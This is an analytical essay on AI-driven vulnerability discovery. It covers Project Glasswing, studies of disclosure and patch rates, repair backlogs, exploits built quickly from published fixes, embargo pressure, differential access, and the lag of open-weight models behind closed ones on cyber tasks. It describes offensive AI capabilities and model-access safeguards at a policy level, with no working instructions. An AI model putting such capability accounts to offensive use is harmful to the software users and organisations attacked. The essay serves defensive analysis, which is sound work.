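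There is little sign that programmers were introducing fewer flaws over time before AI began writing much of the code. In OpenBSD, about 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first, and 62% of the reported flaws came from that first version. The old code therefore seems to have had many of the flaws mainly because there was so much of it. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Dana, 2024) quotes a study of open-source projects that found no evidence that the number of new vulnerabilities fell significantly over time.

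AI could raise or lower the number of new flaws. If programmers with AI agents write twice as much code and make half as many mistakes per line, they add as many flaws as before. The same agents can check the code before release, but a small company in a hurry may use them only to write it.

WeLiveSecurity argues that the current surge in discoveries may peak and then decline, because AI could eventually work through the backlog of old software while developers use the same tools to clean up new software before releasing it. The article acknowledges that this may be "misplaced optimism". The argument is sound for software whose developers do both, but a lot of old software no longer has any developers, so nobody will fix the flaws AI finds in it.

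### One balance or many?

The broadest study of how AI might change the balance between attackers and defenders is *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its general character. He then considered how different levels of AI progress would affect each one and identified 44 expected effects, some of which help attackers and others defenders. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary and uncertain.

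CSET concludes that no single answer applies to all attackers and defenders, because their goals and methods vary too much. The attackers include states, criminals, activists, terrorists, thrill seekers and disloyal employees. The defenders range from national governments to small firms that can't afford a security team. CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster pace of discovery, but it considers this outcome far from guaranteed.

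The small model gives the same answer when each defender has its own value of d. Suppose a browser maker uses very good tools and fixes 95% of its flaws first, which leaves the attacker with 10 usable flaws out of 1,000. The supplier of the clinics' booking software could use the same tools but never does, so its d stays at 0.1. When the attacker's tools improve from weak to very good, the number of usable flaws in the booking software rises from 18 to 180. An average of the two would hide the fact that the same technical progress makes the browser safer and the booking software less safe.

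### How to tell whether the stock is shrinking

The number of flaws found is a poor guide to how many remain. According to WeLiveSecurity, Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 169 flaws in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. The increase could mean that Microsoft was rapidly using up a finite stock of flaws, or that better tools had revealed a much larger stock. The count also depends on how much work goes into finding and fixing flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes become rarer as flaws run out, and found that the number of fixes in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of people making them.

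A better test would be to run the same model, with the same instructions and budget, on successive versions of a program. If each run found fewer flaws per thousand dollars than the last, there would be fewer flaws left that the model could find. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with a newer model to see whether it could find flaws the first one couldn't. In the Anthropic experiment, the agents that worked together kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they had not come close to running out of flaws to find in those 15 projects.

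Researchers could separate progress on old flaws from the effect of new code by tracing when each flaw entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did. Defenders are gaining if old flaws become harder to find and new releases contain fewer flaws per thousand lines. If old flaws become harder to find but new releases don't improve, defenders may be clearing one backlog of flaws while developers create another.

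The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, and 40 are the same. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the flaws that such searches can find, which suggests a total of 200. Together the teams found 140, so about 60 remain. If both teams use the same model, they will find more of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low, so the searches need to differ as much as possible.

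Exploit prices and lifetimes are indirect evidence. If usable flaws were becoming scarce, buyers would probably pay more for exploits even though searching for flaws had become cheaper. An average exploit lifetime well below 6.9 years would show that defenders were finding the flaws attackers hold, though attackers might still be able to replace them easily.

The most direct measurement would start from the flaws that attackers use. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. For each one, researchers could run the AI tools that defenders had at the time on the vulnerable code, without specifying where the flaw was. If the tools found 20 of the 22, they were already good enough, and either nobody had searched that code or the fix had come too late. If they found only two, attackers would be finding flaws that defenders' tools could not yet find.

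## Do defenders get flaws fixed in time?

Attackers can still use a flaw after defenders find it, until somebody writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. The formula for usable flaws combined finding and fixing into one step, but different people do the two jobs, and one can be much slower than the other. Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of whether fixing keeps up with finding, because it suddenly gave some of the world's biggest software makers a much better way to find flaws.

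### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It wanted the makers of important software to repair it before attackers had equally capable models. Mosk lists twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Together they make many of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network devices that other organisations run. They received the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source projects, and many had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.

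IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join at any stage, because Anthropic's terms bar them from using any of its models.

Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to the company's first update on the programme. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

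It did give figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

| High or critical flaws in open-source projects | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, on its own rating | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
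| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows don't nest perfectly, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked. Anthropic sent 1,129 of these, and the 530 includes those the model rated high or critical.

When people checked the model's reports, nine in ten described a real flaw. But a few months into the search, they had checked only 28% of the serious reports, and maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws they had been told about. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

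Anthropic gives three reasons why so few patches had landed. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period its policy allows for repairs. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Finally, open-source maintainers were already overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, and the 455 still open could only raise it.

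Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model. They didn't have to write a report for a stranger, wait for a volunteer to read it or agree on a publication date, so much of the delay in open-source repair seems to come from reporting flaws to someone else to fix. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty.

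### Did the partners disclose more flaws?

Anthropic has an interest in its programme looking successful, and its counts stop in May. Mosk's study, published in November 2026, uses public records instead. It covers the twelve launch partners and IBM from October 2025 to September 2026, the six months before the launch and the six months after.

Disclosures might have risen in 2026 without Glasswing, so Mosk compares the change at these 13 firms with the change at 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference in growth is the effect of access. By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more per firm each month, from an average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

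Mosk also includes Russian firms in the comparison, but they provide little evidence. Few Russian companies publish flaws in the international list, and the nine in the sample contributed only ten vulnerabilities.

A second check compares members with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, that were not members at the launch. The estimated increase is only about 40%, and the evidence for it is weaker. This comparison has to end in May because some of these firms may have joined the programme after that. The increase measured against the Chinese firms was also modest at first, about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so the shorter period may explain most of the gap between the two estimates.

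The launch may not account for the whole effect either, because Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's ordinary models, and one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. That figure may be too low, because any effect of the partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March is then counted towards the older model.

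The extra flaws were of many kinds. AI-assisted teams found roughly twice as many flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing check in the clinics' booking software. The increase was about the same for flaws that a crash or a crafted input can confirm. This is better evidence than the benchmarks provide that such teams can find flaws like the missing check, at least when they have the source code and know what the software is supposed to do.

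The firms were publishing new reports as well as old ones. The median time from reserving a flaw's identifier to publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. Reports from outsiders also tripled, even though independent researchers did not have the model, so other AI tools probably account for part of the increase.

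### Did repairs slow down?

If engineers had to fix twice as many flaws with the same staff, each fix might take longer. Mosk checks for this using data from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, passes them to software makers, and records when it reports each flaw and when the maker ships a fix. The firms with access did not become slower than other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also looks at Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users. Their median time to ship a fix for a flaw in the Glasswing firms' software stayed at one day after publication.

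Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The Zero Day Initiative publishes a flaw once the fix is ready, and a distribution can only ship a fix that exists. So if engineers kept fixing some flaws as quickly as ever but left a thousand others unfixed on a private list, these figures would not change.

There are signs of such a list. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks. At 470 a month, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 organisations, and companies can often fix flaws in their own online services without publishing anything. Even so, Mosk concludes that fixing flaws may replace finding them as the limiting step.

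### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk estimates that access lowered this share by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. Most of the fall came from zero-days, which in this study means flaws that attackers were already using when the maker disclosed them.

| Share of disclosed flaws | Change against Chinese firms | Change against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
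|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.9 points, from 1.4% | −0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | −1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Already exploited at disclosure | −0.8 points, from 1.2% | −0.9 points, from 1.4% |

The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited does not show that attacks were prevented. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these (1.7%) within three months. If the firms disclosed 760 flaws a month and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 0.9%. Average disclosures rose about fourfold in absolute terms, which would cut the share by three quarters if the number of exploited flaws stayed constant. That is more than the fall Mosk estimates. Mosk calls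 this effect dilution and treats the decline as suggestive.

Companies often learn about a zero-day by catching somebody using it, whereas scanning code reveals flaws without any attack. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning to the list therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

If Glasswing were leaving attackers with fewer flaws to exploit, the number of zero-days in these products should fall. So far it has not, but this is weak evidence against the programme. The products have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see within half a year. Before the launch, attackers had also already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September, and such exploits can last for years. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms' products but not a moderate rise or fall.

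The study does show that attackers weren't using most of the additional flaws and didn't start within three months. That answers one fear about the programme, that publishing so many flaws would give attackers a list of targets. The new flaws didn't look safer than the old ones, since a standard scoring system predicted the same chance of exploitation for both. The number with public exploit code, which researchers often publish as a demonstration, rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures.

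Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws available. If so, the other flaws with working exploit code will go unexploited only while attackers lack the labour to use them, and AI agents can supply that labour.

A wider count also showed little sign of a wave of attacks in the first half of the year. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in those six months and called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. Its count does not cover August, when Google recorded 22 exploited zero-days, about twice the earlier monthly rate.

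### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed software companies in the world as launch partners, so their repair times are weak evidence of how quickly a firm with three programmers fixes flaws. The group is also small, at thirteen firms. However, the rise in disclosures still appears when Mosk leaves out any one of them, and Mosk finds no effect when testing a false launch date a year earlier.

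The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Five of them, mostly makers of routers and other network equipment, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days and has restricted sharing them abroad. Mosk finds no sign that China tightened these rules in April 2026, which would have made Glasswing look more effective than it was, and Chinese disclosures rose after the launch. Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to appear in the records, a median of 175 days after publication, so only eight Chinese flaws in the study period were known to have been exploited within three months. This makes the exploitation estimates much less reliable than the disclosure estimates.

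The study's largest gap is that it can't show whether anyone installed the patches. It measures what software makers did, so it can't establish whether users such as the clinics are any safer.

### Outside researchers move to other code

Mosk also follows 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such specialism, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. These specialists were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they kept searching but in different code.

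For researchers who had done most of their work on the Glasswing firms' code, the drop is small, about one flaw per person every two years. Part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Newcomers made up for the lost reports, so total outside reports to these firms tripled even as the specialists moved away.

Mosk expects the shift to spread the benefits of Glasswing to software that the model hasn't reached. That is plausible if the companies receiving the extra reports can handle them. A researcher who reports flaws to a small supplier instead of Microsoft moves work from a large security team to a company that may not have a security team.

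### How a repair queue grows

In a hypothetical small open-source project, volunteers have 20 hours a week for security. Checking a report takes one hour, and fixing a real flaw takes four more. Before AI, the project gets five reports a week, two of them real. These take 13 hours, so the volunteers keep up. Then AI tools bring in four times as many reports of the same quality.

| Situation | Reports per week | Real flaws per week | Hours needed | Keeps up with 20 hours? |
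|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 2 | 13 | Yes |
| Four times as many reports | 20 | 8 | 52 | No |
| The same, with false reports filtered out | 8 | 8 | 40 | No |
| The same, with AI cutting each fix to one hour | 20 | 8 | 28 | No |
| Both improvements | 8 | 8 | 16 | Yes |

In the second row, the volunteers can handle only about eight of the 20 weekly reports, so the queue grows by about 12 a week. Each new report waits behind all the earlier ones. After eight weeks, that wait reaches 90 days, so a finder who follows the usual deadline will publish the flaw before anyone has looked at it. After a year, the queue contains about 640 reports, around 256 of them real flaws.

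The volunteers now fix three flaws a week instead of two, and those 256 flaws were in the code before anyone reported them, so in one sense the software has improved. But more people now know about the open flaws, some will publish them, and attackers can run the same tools. In this example, neither filtering out false alarms nor drafting fixes with AI is enough alone, but together they let the volunteers keep up. Anthropic's human checkers do the filtering. Drafting fixes works only if a maintainer can approve each patch within an hour, and reviewers in DARPA's contest data rejected many patches that had passed every automatic check.

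Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turns this kind of queue into a mathematical model. Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws, λ the share of them that people would find each week without AI, k the factor by which AI speeds up the search, and θ the share of findings that need action. If the organisation can repair at most μ flaws a week, the backlog stays under control as long as

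θ × k × λ × U < μ

The volunteers used to receive reports of two real flaws a week and can fix about three, so they can keep up if that number is multiplied by a k of up to about 1.5. At a k of 4, they would receive eight a week and leave about five unfixed.

Whether the backlog then grows forever depends on how many flaws new code adds. AI can't keep finding more flaws than programmers create, because each discovery leaves one fewer to find. Suppose the project starts with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, AI finds 0.8% of the remaining ones each week, and the volunteers fix three. If new code adds one flaw a week, discoveries start at eight a week and drop below three after about three years. The backlog then peaks at roughly 310 known flaws and starts to shrink. If new code adds four flaws a week, discoveries never fall below three, and the backlog grows without limit. Faghani distinguishes these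 two cases, a temporary shock and a lasting overload. Mozilla's prediction that flaws will run out assumes a temporary shock.

In the model, overload also leaves dangerous flaws waiting behind trivial ones, because reports arrive faster than people can sort them. A team with a long backlog could still be fairly safe if it always fixed the worst flaw first, but somebody needs time to work out which flaw is the worst.

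Faghani also simulates networks of 260 connected systems, in which an intruder who compromises one system can spread to others. In a network with a few central hubs, when flaws were discovered eight times faster, doubling the repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66 (lower is better). *Segmentation*, which limits how easily an intruder moves between systems, gave 0.83, and the two together gave 0.62. These results favour faster repair, although the paper's abstract says that segmentation can work better in such networks. Faghani chose the simulation's numbers instead of fitting them to a real organisation, so the results don't show which measure a hospital should pay for first.

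### From patch to exploit

How long a flaw can safely wait depends on how fast attackers work. In Faghani's model, the dangerous period is the time defenders take to repair a flaw minus the time attackers take to build a reliable exploit. Suppose the clinic installs updates 30 days after its supplier releases them, and attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into an exploit. The clinic is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, that exposure grows to 28 days. To get back to 10 days, the clinic would have to install updates within 12 days of their release.

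Attackers had begun to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and widespread attacks before AI agents could develop exploits. Google Cloud notes that Chinese espionage groups did this by developing exploits quickly and passing them to one another.

According to Otto, the automated attack that Google described in November 2026 used several AI agents to continuously compare widely used software before and after each update and work out which flaws the maker had fixed and how to exploit them. Skilled people have long done this by hand, but they had to decide which patches were worth the effort. A system that runs all the time can try every patch, including those for obscure programs.

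Otto also describes what happened after 21 October, when developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders can't ignore them, because one working exploit is enough for an attack, but testing them all takes time that could go into installing the patch.

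Neither case includes a measured time from patch to exploit. Mosk couldn't estimate one for the Glasswing firms, because attackers began exploiting only five of the firms' launch-period flaws within 90 days of disclosure. That small number is reassuring about the spring and early summer, but it is weaker evidence about the period since attackers automated the whole process.

### When a rumour is enough

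Attackers may not even need the finished patch. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a library for web programs written in the language OCaml. The flaw let a visitor request files outside the folder that a website meant to share. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, posted the proposed fix publicly so that other developers could review it. Within minutes, Madhavapeddy's own web server was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its shared folder.

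Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Madhavapeddy's estimate of about ten minutes. Developers would usually spend several days reviewing such a fix and aim to publish the new version within two weeks. On that schedule, attackers could have a week or more to try the flaw before ordinary users can get the patch.

Madhavapeddy then found that AI agents could locate the flaw given only a rough idea of what it was. An attacker with the same information could have exploited it before the fix became public.

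This is one maintainer's experience, and the probes alone don't prove that an AI agent read the fix. Attackers have tried similar requests on websites for decades, and simple scanners send them all day. The exact match and the timing make coincidence less likely, but nobody can tell from a log who sent a request or why. The experiment with agents is stronger evidence about what is possible, although Madhavapeddy knew the answer and could recognise it when an agent found it. An attacker following a vague rumour would have to check more false leads.

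### Secret repair periods under pressure

Open-source developers usually fix serious flaws under an embargo, warning only the most affected users before publishing the details and the fix together. This works only if outsiders can't find the flaw before the embargo ends. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. He also reports Willison's view that current embargoes look incompatible with how quickly flaws can now be found.

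Each person who learns of a flaw can leak a hint about it, and each visible change to the code can reveal one. When attackers needed a detailed hint to find the flaw, a careful team could avoid giving one. If they need only the name of the affected component, asking an expert for help or postponing a release may give the flaw away. Others may also find the flaw independently, as Red Hat's Lang already sees happen during embargoes, and an attacker who found it would not report it.

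Fast attackers are a reason to shorten embargoes, but maintainers with long queues need more time. According to Anthropic, if a patch appears before the usual 90 days are up, finders wait about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. A project with a three-month backlog needs all 90 days to reach the report. The 45 days protect users only if attackers can't work out the flaw from the patch, and Google's finding suggests that some now can. A one-week deadline would suit a company that can write, test and deliver a fix in that time, but most of the flaws handled by the volunteers with 20 hours a week would be published before they were fixed.

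Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes faster and make updates easier to install, and organisations to test and install patches sooner. It also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping complete logs. These would help the clinic even if its supplier had a year-long backlog of fixes. But installing updates faster leaves less time to test them, so more of them will break something.

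### The burden on volunteer maintainers

The volunteers who maintain open-source software are the least able to speed up their fixes. Anthropic says they were already flooded with poor AI-written reports when it sent its own, better ones. Maintainers have to read each report to tell whether it is any good, so the poor reports delay work on the good ones.

Even minor flaws take up maintainers' time. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, every flaw found in curl in the last few years was of low or medium severity, and the last serious one dates from October 2023. Curl's maintainers still have to read each report, decide whether it is true, and write a fix if it is.

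Funding for finding flaws has also far exceeded funding for fixing them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because partners can also use the model to write patches. But a volunteer without access to the model gets only the reports. Anthropic has since begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort and process those reports.

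According to a reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy's proposals for such projects include developing security fixes in private, releasing updates continuously instead of in batches, and using *virtual patching*, in which a network provider blocks attacks before they reach unpatched software. The reader says Madhavapeddy also pointed out that small projects lack access to the best models and asked Glasswing to include OCaml.

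Each proposal has a drawback. Private development means that fewer people review an open-source fix before its release. Continuous releases help only users who install them continuously, and virtual patching needs a provider between the attacker and the software. A clinic whose booking website runs behind a large commercial network could get that protection for the site within hours, but not for the old computers in its back office.

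## How long can defenders keep a head start?

Repairing software and installing the fixes takes weeks or months, so defenders gain most from a new model if they get it well before attackers do. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing around this idea. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had named the idea *differential access* almost a year earlier, in May 2025.

### Three ways to favour defenders

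Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of an AI capability than attackers can get. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

Under *promote access*, a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as possible, for instance by publishing a model's weights or paying for defenders to use it. *Manage access* is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its users are and gives them different permissions. The maker of an operating system might get a model with almost no safeguards, while a small security company could have it write a demonstration exploit but not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary, restricted version. *Deny by default* is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a model that would let a minor criminal group attack as effectively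 as a major state. Only a few selected defenders could use it, or the developer might keep the model to itself and test other organisations' defences for them.

All three approaches give defenders priority. Even a developer that denies access by default should look for ways to let defenders benefit, because attackers may steal or build a comparable model. Defenders who had never worked with such a model would then be unprepared for attacks that use one, a situation that IAPS calls an *offensive overhang*. IAPS criticises developers for asking how people could misuse a capability without also working out which defenders need it.

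A clinic would not qualify for a restricted model and couldn't do much with one. IAPS therefore recommends giving access to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and security companies. That access makes those organisations attractive targets, since a thief who steals one of their logins may be able to use the model too.

### Early access for a few firms

One scheme IAPS proposed in 2025 was a small coalition of AI developers and major software organisations. IAPS's examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all became Glasswing partners. But in *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that such a coalition is only part of what they and their IAPS colleagues meant by differential access.

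Ee and Kraprayoon compare early access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. The time gained is an *adaptation buffer*, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The buffer also delays useful products, makes a developer's claims hard for outsiders to check, and separates organisations that have the model from those that don't. Ee and Kraprayoon think these drawbacks can be worth accepting, but only if society uses the time to protect the organisations left out.

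They would start by deciding who needs help first. Water, power, transport and communications come high on their list, along with shared software whose failure would affect many sectors at once. Next, somebody would have to turn the model into tools that work in those places. A water utility can't try out an AI agent on its real pumps, so it might test it on a digital copy of its control system. An American government programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch software flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building a digital hospital for testing. Finally, engineers would have to install the tools on site at the utilities and hospitals, working with the staff, who can't be expected to do it alone.

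Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to lead this work because security companies have little reason to design products for small customers that differ widely from one another. Like the clinic, these customers used to be fairly safe because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them.

Their diagnosis is convincing, but their timetable is too slow. By their own account, training enough skilled people could take years, while open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about eight months. Attackers would probably move through several generations of models before the programme reached most hospitals.

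### Measuring the gap

The head start ends, at the latest, when anyone can download a model as good as the one defenders received first. The developer of a downloadable, or open-weight, model can't recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers find the closed models that score about the same as the best open-weight model and check how much earlier they came out.

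In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. CAISI also found a four-month gap. On simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going over many steps, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gave an estimate for GLM-5.3. The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

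| Measured by | Open-weight models | Gap on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June) and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | About 5 months after Mythos 5 (June) |

The testers used different tasks and methods, so the table is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. The gap has stayed at roughly half a year while the models on both sides have become much better. It seems to be wider on cyber tasks than on general ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so defenders whose rules forbid Chinese models lose about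 three more months, while attackers have no such rules.

Half a year makes a large difference to what a model can do. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 just before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had completed in the spring. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It took over the network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On ExploitBench, it reached the final step in none of the 41 tasks, compared with 20 for the leading models.

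The 17 steps are close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, averaged on the same network, so this large difference in steps amounts to a gap of only about five months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research found a similar gap, with open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also found that the length of cyber task a model can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months. On those figures, open models could do tasks about half as long as closed models could.

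The gap also depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports scores that Z.ai published in August. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym but scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on other exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. Defenders with restricted models therefore have a clearer lead in exploiting flaws than in finding them, although finding them is the skill they need more.

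Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a long attack run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same run would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network, but criminals who attack thousands of ordinary victims may still prefer it for its price.

An attacker may not have to wait for open weights. The Chinese espionage group of 2025 used Anthropic's own product, so it had no delay. Attackers without expensive servers have to wait longer because they can't run the largest open models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. In an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware had matched the general ability of frontier models within a year.

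### What half a year buys

Anthropic's disclosure rules allow about four and a half months in total for repairing a flaw and installing the fix. If defenders have a lead of six and a half months, they can finish both steps for a flaw reported in the first two months before an open-weight model could find it. There isn't enough time for a flaw they report in the fourth month, or for one that waits in a volunteer's queue for a year.

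The lead starts again with each new model. Suppose a browser maker runs every new model on its code immediately and finishes the repairs within four months. Attackers using open-weight models will then be two months too late to exploit most of those flaws, however good the models become. If the repairs take eight months, attackers will have about two months with each model to exploit flaws that are still unrepaired. The booking software's supplier, which is outside the programmes, has no lead, because it gets an unrestricted model only when somebody publishes the weights, on the same day as the criminals.

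A published fix can also end the lead early, because a weaker model may be good enough to exploit a flaw that the fix reveals. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla had published fixes in Firefox's source code before it shipped them to users. For all six versions, the model used only information that was public at release to build a web page that stole a file from any visitor who opened it. The researchers allowed 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12.

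Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost over $100,000 because the team first had to build a realistic test environment and try out its methods. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that work. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The team spent roughly another $100,000 on Chrome without a successful attack, but doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

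Firefox and Chrome release updates every week, more often than most software, but a week was still too long for Firefox. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla already keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. Keeping the reports private doesn't help if a model can work out the flaw from the changed code.

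Keeping source code private protects software makers less than it used to. Working out what a patch changed in a compiled program once took rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model used eight of them to develop attacks that took full control of the machine. Nobody has yet published the same test with an open-weight model.

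*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a newsletter piece, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. Uren wrote this in June, and by November anyone with enough servers could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The prediction looks sound, but delay can still help some defenders. Half a year is long enough for a browser maker to fix hundreds of flaws, though far too short for a hospital to replace its old machines.

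Some people who favour open models have also become less certain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered those risks after a run of critical disclosures in October, including flaws in PHP and the software-development platform GitLab. Lambert's best guess is that patching has sped up out of public view, with more people and money going into it, and that the rise in disclosed flaws will take a long time to level off.

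### Safeguards that block defenders

Developers want to sell capable models to the public without giving attackers the models' skill at finding vulnerabilities. One method is to check requests automatically and either refuse the risky ones or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic does the latter with Claude Fable 5. An attacker then loses access to the best model's skill, but a user whose harmless request triggers the safeguard still gets an answer.

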